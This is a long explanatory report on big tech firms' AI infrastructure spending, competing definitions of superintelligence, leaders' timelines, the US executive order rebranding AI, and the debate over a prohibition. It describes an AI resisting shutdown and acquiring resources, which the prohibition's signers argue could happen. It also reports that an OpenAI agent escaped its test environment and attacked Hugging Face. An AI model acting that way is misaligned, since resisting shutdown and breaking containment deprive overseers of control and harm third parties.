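# Big technology firms' AI infrastructure spending and the stated aim of building superintelligence

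## What the spending buys and what "superintelligence" means

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, expect to spend a combined $720–740 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), a running tally of the four companies' accounts. Much of that goes into data centers, buildings full of computers that the firms use for their own services and rent to others. The industry calls these four companies hyperscalers because they run data centers at the largest scale, and some counts add Oracle as a fifth. Some leaders of these companies, and of the AI developers that rent their computers, say they are building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Meta named its AI laboratory Meta Superintelligence Labs. Others avoid the word, and Fitzgerald found no mention of it in what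 Amazon and Google told investors about the third quarter of 2026.

Several steps lie between the aim and any result. The aim has to be a real reason for the spending, though an ordinary, profitable cloud business might explain much of it. The money has to become working computing power, which takes chips, electricity and years of construction. For superintelligence to arrive on the dates forecasters discuss, more computing power has to make AI more capable, and the gains have to continue, perhaps with AI doing some of the research. Spending on this scale also affects oversight, because it changes what a company stands to lose by slowing down for safety and gives governments something large and visible to watch. Bengio, Clare and colleagues, in the *International AI Safety Report* (2026), describe the data center investments as a bet by developers that computing power will continue to matter.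 They find it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically.

### Inside an AI data center

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the industry, defines an AI data center as any group of neighboring buildings that share an owner or operator and contain hardware specialized for AI. The most important hardware is the accelerator, a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Nvidia sells the best-known kind, the graphics processing unit (GPU), while Google and Amazon design their own accelerators. Fast memory beside each accelerator holds the AI model as it runs, and network links let thousands of accelerators share one job.

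Chips exchange data faster when they sit close together, so engineers pack them into racks. One standard Nvidia rack stands a little over two meters tall and holds 72 GPUs. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, its processors use more than 100 kilowatts, enough for 100 American homes and about ten times what a rack in an ordinary data center uses. Fans and air conditioning cannot remove that much heat, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, and large chillers outside the building release it. The chillers are hard to hide, and Epoch AI uses satellite pictures of them to estimate how much power a site can draw.

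The electricity comes from the grid, on-site gas turbines or both, with diesel generators as backup. Plans for one data center that serves the AI developer Anthropic include 238 diesel generators. Epoch AI's breakdown implies that accelerators use about 41% of the power at peak operation. The processors, storage and switches around them use about another 30%, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses account for the rest.

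In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a typical data center costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion going to computing hardware and $14 billion to the building, electrical and cooling equipment, labor and land. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, from the investment research firm Bernstein, gives a finer breakdown: around 6% for generators and turbines, 5% for transformers, 4% for cooling and 3–4% for memory makers. In both estimates, computing equipment takes the largest share of the money. It also ages faster than anything else on the site.

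### How to count the money and the machines

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a firm spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. The firm deducts this spending from profits over several years, whereas it deducts wages and electricity bills as they arise. Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years, and 35% to data centers, which last between seven and 40 years. So if Alphabet buys $6 billion of servers, its profits fall by about $1 billion a year for six years. The annual cost depends heavily on how long the equipment is assumed to last. Epoch AI's model puts the total cost of a one-gigawatt data center at $8.5 billion a year, which rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years and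 falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

Capex totals also include spending that has little to do with AI. Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, of which Fitzgerald attributes $51.1 billion to its cloud division.

Compute, the industry's word for computing power, can be counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic on decimal numbers, such as one multiplication. Training a recent frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, takes around 10²⁶ FLOP. Ostrovsky (2026) estimates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that if every person on Earth did one per second, this would take about 400 million years. A chatbot's answer takes around 10¹⁴ FLOP, so one training run involves about as much arithmetic as a trillion answers.

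Epoch AI compares fleets of different chips by converting them into equivalents of one Nvidia model, the H100. Google's TPUv7, for example, performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure uses each chip's peak speed, which chips rarely reach in real work.

The industry more often states the size of a data center in gigawatts of capacity, the electrical power the site can draw. One gigawatt is the output of a large nuclear plant (Quartz, 2026) and would serve around a million American homes. Published figures can mislead because some cover the whole facility and others only the computing equipment. Epoch AI's database lists Stargate Abilene, a Texas site that serves OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at 824 megawatts of computing equipment. Cooling and other overheads typically add 20–50%, so the whole site might draw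 1.0 to 1.2 gigawatts at full load.

Gigawatts also understate growth in compute, since newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI disclosed that its capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, a nine- or tenfold rise. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose about 17-fold over the same two years.

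### What the computers do all day

AI developers use compute mainly for training, experiments and inference. Training produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers using huge amounts of data. Experiments test research ideas, many of which fail. Inference means running a finished model for its users. In 2024, OpenAI used more of its compute for R&D, which covers training and experiments, than for inference. In 2025, it split its compute roughly evenly between the two.

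The final training run, which produces the model people use, is a small part of compute spending. Epoch AI estimates that it accounts for less than a quarter of R&D compute spending at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. If that held for OpenAI in 2025, less than an eighth of its total compute went into final training runs. A new data center is therefore used mainly for research and for running models for customers, rather than for training one enormous model.

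Hyperscalers also rent compute to all sorts of customers, and Google and Meta run AI systems that choose advertisements and posts, an older and very lucrative business. In May 2026 Epoch AI concluded that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers. The hyperscalers' capex is therefore almost certainly far higher than the amount spent on pursuing superintelligence.

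### Owners and renters

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The best-known AI developers own very little. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly everything they use, while Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs compete with other divisions for a share of their parent companies' huge fleets. SpaceXAI, formerly Elon Musk's xAI, is the exception among the newer developers because it owned most of its machines before SpaceX acquired it.

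| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Alphabet (parent) |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta (parent) |
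| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX (parent) |

*Estimates: Epoch AI.*

Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing shows how little of a renter's spending appears as capex. The company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By the end of June it had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026) reports that an amended filing commits Anthropic to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. The buildings and chips are on other companies' balance sheets, and Anthropic's promise to pay helps those companies finance them.

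The firm that spends on the infrastructure is often not the one that aims to build superintelligence. For example, Oracle owns the hardware at Stargate Abilene, and OpenAI decides how to use it. The division is not strict, though. Meta rents some compute from Google and from CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company, and SpaceX has begun renting capacity to Anthropic and Google. Anthropic plans to set up its own data centers as part of compute spending that could reach $567 billion, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

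### AGI and superintelligence

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would outdo humans in every intellectual activity, and predicted that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) traces the idea from Good to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definition is the source of the modern usage. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Those fields include wisdom and dealing with other people as well as creative work in science. The definition leaves open what the intellect is made of (computers or cultured brain tissue, for example) and whether it is conscious.

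Bostrom ruled out companies and the scientific community as superintelligences. They can do things no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they do worse than one person at many tasks, such as holding a live conversation. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* kept the core of his earlier definition but compared the machine with "humans" instead of the best human brains, in a passage that *AI as IA* (2025) quotes.

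Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower bar than superintelligence. It means AI about as capable as humans across most intellectual work. Writers often use the two terms interchangeably, though the gap between them can be enormous. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, defines AGI as matching the median human on most cognitive tasks. Bostrom excluded companies from his definition of superintelligence, but this paper requires a superintelligence to outperform large organizations. It suggests a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and that finishes in a tenth of the time or less. A system that only matched human experts across the board would fall between AGI and superintelligence.

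### Why no agreed test exists

A test of either level would have to specify which tasks count and which humans set the standard, and researchers don't agree on either. Human intelligence has no settled definition. Some experts have proposed that a machine reaches AGI when it can go online and work out how to make a million dollars. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell called this definition misguided in an interview with Scienceline (2026), and she finds none of the proposed tests satisfactory.

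The Legg-Hutter score, which Genewein and colleagues use as a guide, is a theoretical measure of intelligence, but it doesn't define where superintelligence begins. It is an agent's average performance over every task a computer could in principle pose, with simpler tasks given more weight. The set of tasks is infinite, so nobody can run them all. Even if someone could, the score rises smoothly, so any threshold would be a matter of choice. The human standard also changes, because people with better tools and education can do more. At the extreme, humans could match a superintelligence at anything by building one and asking it. Genewein and colleagues therefore freeze their imaginary experts' technology at 2010, which fixes the definition, although the comparison with those experts will never be run.

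Current systems are also hard to classify because their abilities are so uneven. Genewein and colleagues regard current models as superhuman in many respects but still not general enough for AGI. They cite AI work on open mathematical problems and a 500,000-line program that AI rewrote in another language in under two weeks. Bengio and colleagues, writing in February 2026, noted that leading systems still made mistakes when counting the objects in a picture. Informed people disagree about whether such systems have reached "human level" because they weigh these strengths and failures differently. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 comment in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues, judged that it does. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* recounts that, on a scale devised by Google DeepMind researchers, current systems had reached only "emerging" AGI, one level below "competent".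 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in early 2026 that AGI could arrive in five years.

One response is to stop using human intelligence as the standard. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human intelligence is a bundle of specialized skills, and that the most capable machines need not have the same mix. It proposes measuring how quickly a system learns important new tasks instead. That would at least be measurable, although someone would still have to choose the tasks and decide what speed is enough.

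Large sums have nonetheless depended on the term. Under an October 2025 agreement, Microsoft kept the right to use OpenAI's technology first in products until OpenAI said it had reached AGI, a claim that a panel of experts would have to verify. *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, in Scientific American, notes that it is hard to say how the panel would decide.

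## What company leaders say they are building

There is no agreed test for superintelligence, so each company leader who promises it can define it differently. Mark Zuckerberg describes a personal assistant, Sam Altman an automated scientist, and Masayoshi Son a machine 10,000 times smarter than a person. Other leaders pursue much the same thing under another name, while Amazon's chief executive talks mostly about customers. The dates they give also vary widely, and several have already slipped.

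### Meta

Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025. He explained its purpose in *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter dated July 30, writing that Meta had begun to see "glimpses" of its AI systems improving themselves and that superintelligence was "now in sight". He thought the rest of the decade would probably determine whether the technology empowered individuals or replaced large parts of society.

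Zuckerberg's letter describes a product without defining superintelligence. The product is an AI that knows its user deeply, helps with whatever the user wants to achieve, and runs on glasses that see and hear what the wearer does. He contrasted this with the aims of unnamed rivals who, he wrote, want to automate all valuable work and have humanity "live on a dole of its output".

He returned to the subject on August 10, 2026, in a much longer essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He wrote that people will be able to use "superintelligence beyond human capacity" in the next few years, and that its greatest contribution will be invention, not automation. Among his examples is his own AI agent, which already monitors his sleep and plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter. He also imagines a superintelligent lawyer, a "cybersecurity superintelligence" and a tutor with a PhD in every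 subject. A recipe planner need not be superhuman at all, and most of the other examples would be superhuman in one field, whereas Bostrom's definition requires practically every field. Meta could therefore deliver a good part of what he promises without building a superintelligence in the usual sense.

Meta's position on openness changed most between the two texts. When a company publishes a model's weights, the internal numbers that training produces, anyone can run and alter the model, and the company can't take it back. Zuckerberg had long argued that this was safer than secrecy. In a passage quoted in Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*, he reasoned that if everyone has similar models, institutions with more compute can keep bad actors with less compute in check. But in the 2025 letter, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to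 open source", which Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, took as a sign of retreat.

The retreat ended when the 2026 essay appeared. Axios reported in *Zuckerberg* (2026) that Meta was releasing the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, and would release those of a version of its larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Zuckerberg also promised that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each release meets them.

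### OpenAI

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in the blog post *Reflections* at the start of 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" and was turning its attention to "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that OpenAI was, before anything else, "a superintelligence research company".

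Altman gave no threshold in either piece, but his milestones suggest he has in mind AI that does science, including research on making better AI. He expected systems that produce novel insights to arrive in 2026 and robots that do real-world tasks in 2027. In an October 2025 livestream, he added internal goals of an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

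Altman later gave a more definite timetable, saying at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. He suggested that by the end of 2028, more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centers than outside them. This is a strange measure of superintelligence because it counts total capacity, so enough machines of ordinary human ability would meet it even if none of them outperformed an expert.

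OpenAI set a harder standard that April in a policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, which describes superintelligence as AI that outperforms the smartest humans even when AI is helping them. This standard rises with every new model, because better models also improve the performance of the humans in the comparison.

In 2015, before OpenAI was founded, Altman called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", according to Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*. In *The Gentle Singularity* he proposed that developers first solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on what people really want over the long term, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. Zuckerberg's essay makes clear that he also wants it to be widely available but doesn't think this has to wait for a solution to alignment.

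### Microsoft

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, announced the MAI Superintelligence Team on November 6, 2025, in an essay titled *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. Microsoft's October agreement with OpenAI had freed it to pursue AGI on its own, which their earlier contract had restricted.

Suleyman uses "humanist superintelligence" to mean very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. He wants systems that are aimed at particular problems and mostly confined to particular fields, "carefully calibrated, contextualized, within limits", and he rejects an unbounded, highly autonomous system. Medicine is the first field, and he told Reuters that he could see a path to medical superintelligence within two or three years, which would mean 2027 or 2028.

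Microsoft already had something like a prototype. In June 2025 its researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step puzzles. The diagnostician, human or machine, started with a short description of the patient, asked questions, ordered tests that each had a price, and then named the disease. Microsoft's best system, a program that coordinates several AI models, got 85.5% right. A group of 21 practicing physicians averaged 20%, though they worked without the colleagues, textbooks or AI that doctors would normally turn to in a hard case. A stronger result of this kind might count as superintelligence in Suleyman's sense, but it would fall far short of Bostrom's definition.

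In March 2026 Microsoft put another executive in charge of its Copilot assistant so that Suleyman could concentrate on models. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has shown less enthusiasm than Suleyman for AGI milestones. On a podcast in February 2025, he described companies declaring their own as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He would rather see whether economic growth reaches 10% a year.

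### SpaceX, SoftBank and Alibaba

Elon Musk has given the bluntest definition of superintelligence and the earliest dates for it. In March 2024 he posted that AI would probably be smarter than any human in 2025 and smarter than all humans combined in 2029. In June 2025, when xAI was still a separate company, he told young entrepreneurs in San Francisco that digital superintelligence meant AI "smarter than any human at anything", and that it might arrive that year and would certainly arrive the next. At Davos in January 2026 he said AI might be smarter than any human by the end of 2026 and would be no later than 2027. He said it would be smarter than all humans combined by 2030 or 2031. Both 2024 forecasts had slipped by a year or two in less than two years.

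After SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, Musk tied the goal to computing in orbit. He argued that within two or three years orbit would be the cheapest place to generate AI compute, since solar panels there can collect sunlight almost continuously. He also wrote of making a "sentient sun" to understand the universe, though it's hard to say how literally he meant that.

Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, is one of OpenAI's largest backers. He told shareholders in June 2024 that he was born to bring about artificial superintelligence, which he defined as AI 10,000 times smarter than humans and expected within ten years. He has no unit of measurement behind the 10,000 figure. In Riyadh in October 2024, he estimated that achieving superintelligence by 2035 would require 400 gigawatts of data centers, 200 million chips and $9 trillion.

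At SoftBank's annual meeting in June 2025, Son said he wanted SoftBank to become the leading platform company of the superintelligence era within a decade, much as a few firms came to dominate personal computing and the internet. The aim is to own the infrastructure and a share of the profits while leaving most of the invention to OpenAI.

Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, named AGI as the company's primary goal in February 2025 and announced 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) of spending on cloud and AI over three years. At Alibaba's annual cloud conference in Hangzhou that September, he said AGI was now a certainty but only a starting point on the way to artificial superintelligence. He described three stages in which AI learns from humans, then acts for them, and finally improves itself and surpasses them, but he gave no year for the last stage.

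Wu did, however, predict that only five or six giant cloud platforms would survive worldwide, and he said Alibaba's data centers would use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022. By November 2025 he was telling investors that 380 billion yuan might be too little. Alibaba, like Microsoft and SoftBank, combines its talk of superintelligence with an ordinary plan to sell computing.

### The leaders who use other words

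Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers the term AGI, and his definition is unusually demanding: a system with all the cognitive abilities that humans have, including the ability to come up with major scientific ideas. As one test, he has suggested training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. A system that passed would be well above the median human, the benchmark in his colleagues' definition of AGI.

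In 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said AGI was five to ten years away. At Davos in January 2026 he gave it a 50% chance of arriving by the end of the decade. He doubts that more hardware alone will be enough. He argued that today's models still lack consistent reasoning, long-term planning and the ability to keep learning after training, and that fixing this might take one or two more breakthroughs.

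Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "powerful AI" to "AGI", which he finds too vague and too closely tied to science fiction. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he defined powerful AI as a system that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, could work on its own for days or weeks, and would think 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The computers used to train it could run millions of copies, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

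The definition describes a large, fast and well-coordinated workforce of millions of Nobel-level copies, which matters more than its modest name. Such a workforce comes close to Genewein and colleagues' bar for superintelligence, which is tens of thousands of cooperating experts. It also depends directly on infrastructure, since a smaller data center would run fewer copies.

In 2024 Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. By June 2026 his estimate was later. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if scaling laws, the observed link between computing power and AI ability, held for "only a year or two longer". That points to 2027 or 2028. In the same essay he discussed AI that could do "most cognitive tasks far better than humans", which is effectively superintelligence. He has since called for pacing, in which developers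 deliberately slow gains in capability so that safety work can keep up.

Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, runs the largest data center business and says little about superintelligence. When he told investors in February 2026 that Amazon planned to spend about $200 billion that year, he cited demand, saying the company was earning money from new capacity as fast as it could install it. Amazon does have a team with AGI in its name. In December 2025, Jassy moved it into a larger group that includes the company's chip designers and is led by a longtime cloud executive.

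| Firm and speaker | Preferred term | Meaning | Latest date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Zuckerberg | Personal superintelligence | An assistant for every person, with superhuman ability in at least some fields | The next few years (August 2026) |
| OpenAI, Altman | Superintelligence | AI that outperforms the smartest humans even when they use AI | Early versions around 2028 (February 2026) |
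| Microsoft, Suleyman | Humanist superintelligence | Superhuman ability in chosen fields, within limits that people set | Medicine by 2027–28 (November 2025) |
| SpaceX, Musk | Digital superintelligence | Smarter than any human at anything | 2026 or 2027 (January 2026) |
| SoftBank, Son | Artificial superintelligence | 10,000 times smarter than humans | 2035 (October 2024) |
| Alibaba, Wu | Artificial superintelligence | AI that improves itself and surpasses humans | None |
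| Google DeepMind, Hassabis | AGI | All the cognitive abilities of humans | 50% chance by 2030 (January 2026) |
| Anthropic, Amodei | Powerful AI | Millions of fast copies of a Nobel-level mind | 2027–28 if scaling continues (June 2026) |
| Amazon, Jassy | None | Spending justified by customer demand | None |

These leaders have something to sell, and predicting a near date helps them sell it. Musk and Amodei have repeatedly pushed their earliest dates back by about a year, while Altman and Hassabis have moved theirs closer. Averaging the dates in the table into a single forecast would be a mistake because the leaders are predicting different things. Suleyman could call a medical system a success in 2028 even though it would not meet Musk's standard, while a machine that met Son's standard would meet everyone else's.

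### The US government's "Super Intelligence"

In September 2026 Donald Trump ordered US agencies to call AI "super intelligence", which gave the word another meaning. He told the UN General Assembly that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word artificial "makes it sound fake", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". The first won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026).

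Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, on September 29. It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old term. According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), SI in the order means what federal law already defines as AI, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that humans set.

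That definition has no minimum level of ability, so film recommenders and spam filters meet it. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, pointed out that the new label was already a term of art. Researchers use "superintelligence" to distinguish a possible future system from existing ones, while agencies now use it in federal documents for all of them. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Trump had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Readers could not tell from the name whether anyone had built, or expected to build, a superintelligence.

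The renaming also makes it harder to tell what companies want. Trump posted a two-page document signed by him and six technology leaders, including Musk, Zuckerberg, Amodei and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Amodei and Pichai do not normally describe their companies' work as superintelligence. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) describes the executives' agreement as a separate accord. Because the government uses "Super Intelligence" for AI in general, a signature on a page with that heading is weak evidence of an intention to build superintelligence.

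Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had 60 days to draft a legal definition of SI for Congress and recommend whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. Counted from the signing, the deadline was November 28, 2026. No published draft was known by December 5. The order asks Kratsios to submit a proposal, so he may have done so privately, but the legal definition of AI won't change until Congress passes a new one. In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey expects the mismatch to cause trouble for the people who run companies' AI compliance programs, who will have to work with both vocabularies.

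Some members of Congress want to make superintelligence illegal, and they define it differently. Six days before the executive order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would ban AI able to "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks. The bill would also ban any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Because its threshold starts at matching humans, the ban would cover what Hassabis calls AGI. The executive order uses the same word in a way that could include a spam filter.

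### The call for a prohibition

The best-known objection to the aim of building superintelligence is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. It defines superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. It calls for a prohibition on developing such AI until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The risks it lists include human extinction and the loss of jobs, freedom and control.

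More than 100,000 people have signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists most responsible for modern AI, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook. Other signatories include Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, the conservative strategist Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

The signers' argument is more about control than misuse. An AI is usually more likely to achieve its goal if nobody switches it off and it has more resources, so it has reason to resist its operators even if the goal is harmless. Engineers notice and fix this problem in a weak system, but they may miss it in one that outthinks them at everything, and they might not get a second attempt. Nobody has shown how to guarantee that such a system will behave well, and the signers conclude that developers should have to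 show this before they build one. Russell described this as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense.

Company leaders have acknowledged that the technology they are building could be dangerous. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Suleyman all signed a one-sentence declaration in May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Musk signed a letter that year asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and launched xAI a few months later. They usually defend their work by arguing that someone will build the technology anyway, and that it should be someone careful. Trump makes a similar argument about countries. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said in September 2026, with China in mind.

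If rivals would ignore a prohibition, the countries that obeyed would lose influence over the result and might gain little safety. Supporters answer that this is a reason to negotiate a ban that covers everyone, and the Sanders–Casar bill would make that US policy. The statement's conditions are harder to defend, because its drafters don't say how large a majority of scientists makes a consensus or how to measure public support. Researchers can't agree whether current systems have human-level intelligence, so they would probably argue for years over whether a superhuman one was safe. The signers might accept that, because the prohibition would stay in place in the meantime.

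It's also unclear whom the prohibition would stop. Musk's goal and OpenAI's stated standard clearly fall within the statement's definition. Amodei's country of geniuses probably does too, regardless of its name. Suleyman could say that Microsoft's medical system is exempt because it would be superhuman in one field and deliberately limited outside it, and Zuckerberg could say the same of a superintelligent lawyer. A company could build much of a general system by adding one permitted specialty at a time.

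In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI firms asked the US government to develop a framework for slowing AI development and to strengthen its oversight. According to Platformer, they included Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research. A month later, Meta's chief executive published an argument for going ahead with AI development.

### Zuckerberg's case for giving it to everyone

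In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg says developers cannot make superintelligence safe by perfecting one system and keeping it in responsible hands. He writes that "there is no such thing as a singular benevolent superintelligence" because people want incompatible things, and any single system would have to favor some people over others. He also thinks it odd to respond to a dangerous technology by giving a few institutions extreme power over it. He argues that safety should come from a balance of power, as in a democracy, where people and organizations with competing interests restrain one another.

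Meta's chief executive supports this with a thought experiment. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he reasons, that person could win in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now, when one side can often afford much better lawyers. He applies the same logic to computer security. A lone owner of a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had the same tool, they would use it to find and fix their own weak points first.

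The argument gives a good reason to oppose a monopoly. Many people who worry about AI would agree that one company or government having sole control of a superintelligence would be frightening, even if the system obeyed its owners perfectly. But the argument assumes that each superintelligence does obey its owner. If the systems pursue goals of their own, people do not hold the power that is supposed to be balanced among them, and distributing more copies adds to the systems that need controlling. Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, mainly complains that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of who has the technology and gives little attention to whether anyone can control it.

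Zuckerberg and Platformer both cite an incident from the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI agent that should have been confined to a test environment attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Zuckerberg notes that openly available models helped to patch the vulnerabilities. Platformer concludes that a leading developer couldn't contain its own system, even in a test. Both are right about the facts, but wider access to models would not have prevented the failure of control that led to the attack.

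The courtroom comparison also fits other dangers poorly. A trial has a judge, and a better lawyer on one side can answer a better lawyer on the other. But an attacker with an engineered virus has to succeed only once, while the defenders have to detect the disease, then develop a vaccine, manufacture it and deliver it to billions of people. Giving everyone a superintelligent biologist would speed up the design work on both sides, but factories and clinical trials would still take time. Zuckerberg asks for humility here, observing that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because there's little money in it. But during those decades the work required expertise that few people had, and he proposes removing that requirement.

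Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute rejected Meta's whole plan, telling Fortune (2026) that the company was on a path of "human replacement and disempowerment". He said governments should arrange a pause and steer development toward AI tools that people can control. Zuckerberg would say that restricting what individuals can use leads to the concentration of power he fears. Each man's remedy for one danger could worsen the other, because a prohibition needs a strong authority to enforce it, and no authority can recall a model's weights once they are public.

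Access would also be unequal. Zuckerberg promises free versions for billions of people, but those who want more compute would pay for it through an auction. He relies on this inequality elsewhere in the essay when he argues that police and other defenders will stay ahead of criminals because they can run the same models on more compute and so get "significantly more intelligence" from them. If he is right, the richer party in a lawsuit could also buy more compute and have a better superintelligent lawyer than the other side.

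## How much is being spent and how it is paid for

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, the four largest builders of data centers, expect their combined capital spending to roughly triple in two years, from about $245 billion in 2024 to $720–740 billion in 2026. They spent about $410 billion in 2025. Spending is growing at similar rates at Meta, which often talks about superintelligence, and Alphabet, which rarely uses the word with investors. Meta expects to spend about 3.6 times as much in 2026 as in 2024, and Alphabet about 3.8 times as much.

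| Firm | 2024 | 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | 2026 guidance | On 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78 billion | $128 billion | $78.7 billion | About $220 billion | "Meaningfully more" |
| Alphabet | $53 billion | $91 billion | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion | Will "increase significantly" |
| Microsoft | $76 billion | $118 billion | $45.2 billion | About $170 billion | No dollar figure |
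| Meta | $39 billion | $72 billion | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion | Still working on its budget |
| Total | About $245 billion | About $410 billion | $210 billion | $720–740 billion | |

*All figures are for calendar periods. Amazon's quarterly figure includes finance leases and its annual figures are cash spending.*

Amazon's totals for 2024 and 2025 are its reported operating cash flow minus its reported free cash flow, which is the cash left from operations after capital expenditure. Alphabet's 2025 total is about $91 billion, based on the quarterly figures and growth rates in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). This is the bottom of the $91–93 billion range that Quartz reported in late 2025. The other annual figures come from the firms' own results. Fitzgerald calculates that the four firms' spending in the third quarter of 2026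 equaled 84% of their spending in all of 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $250 billion and provides a check on the figures for that year.

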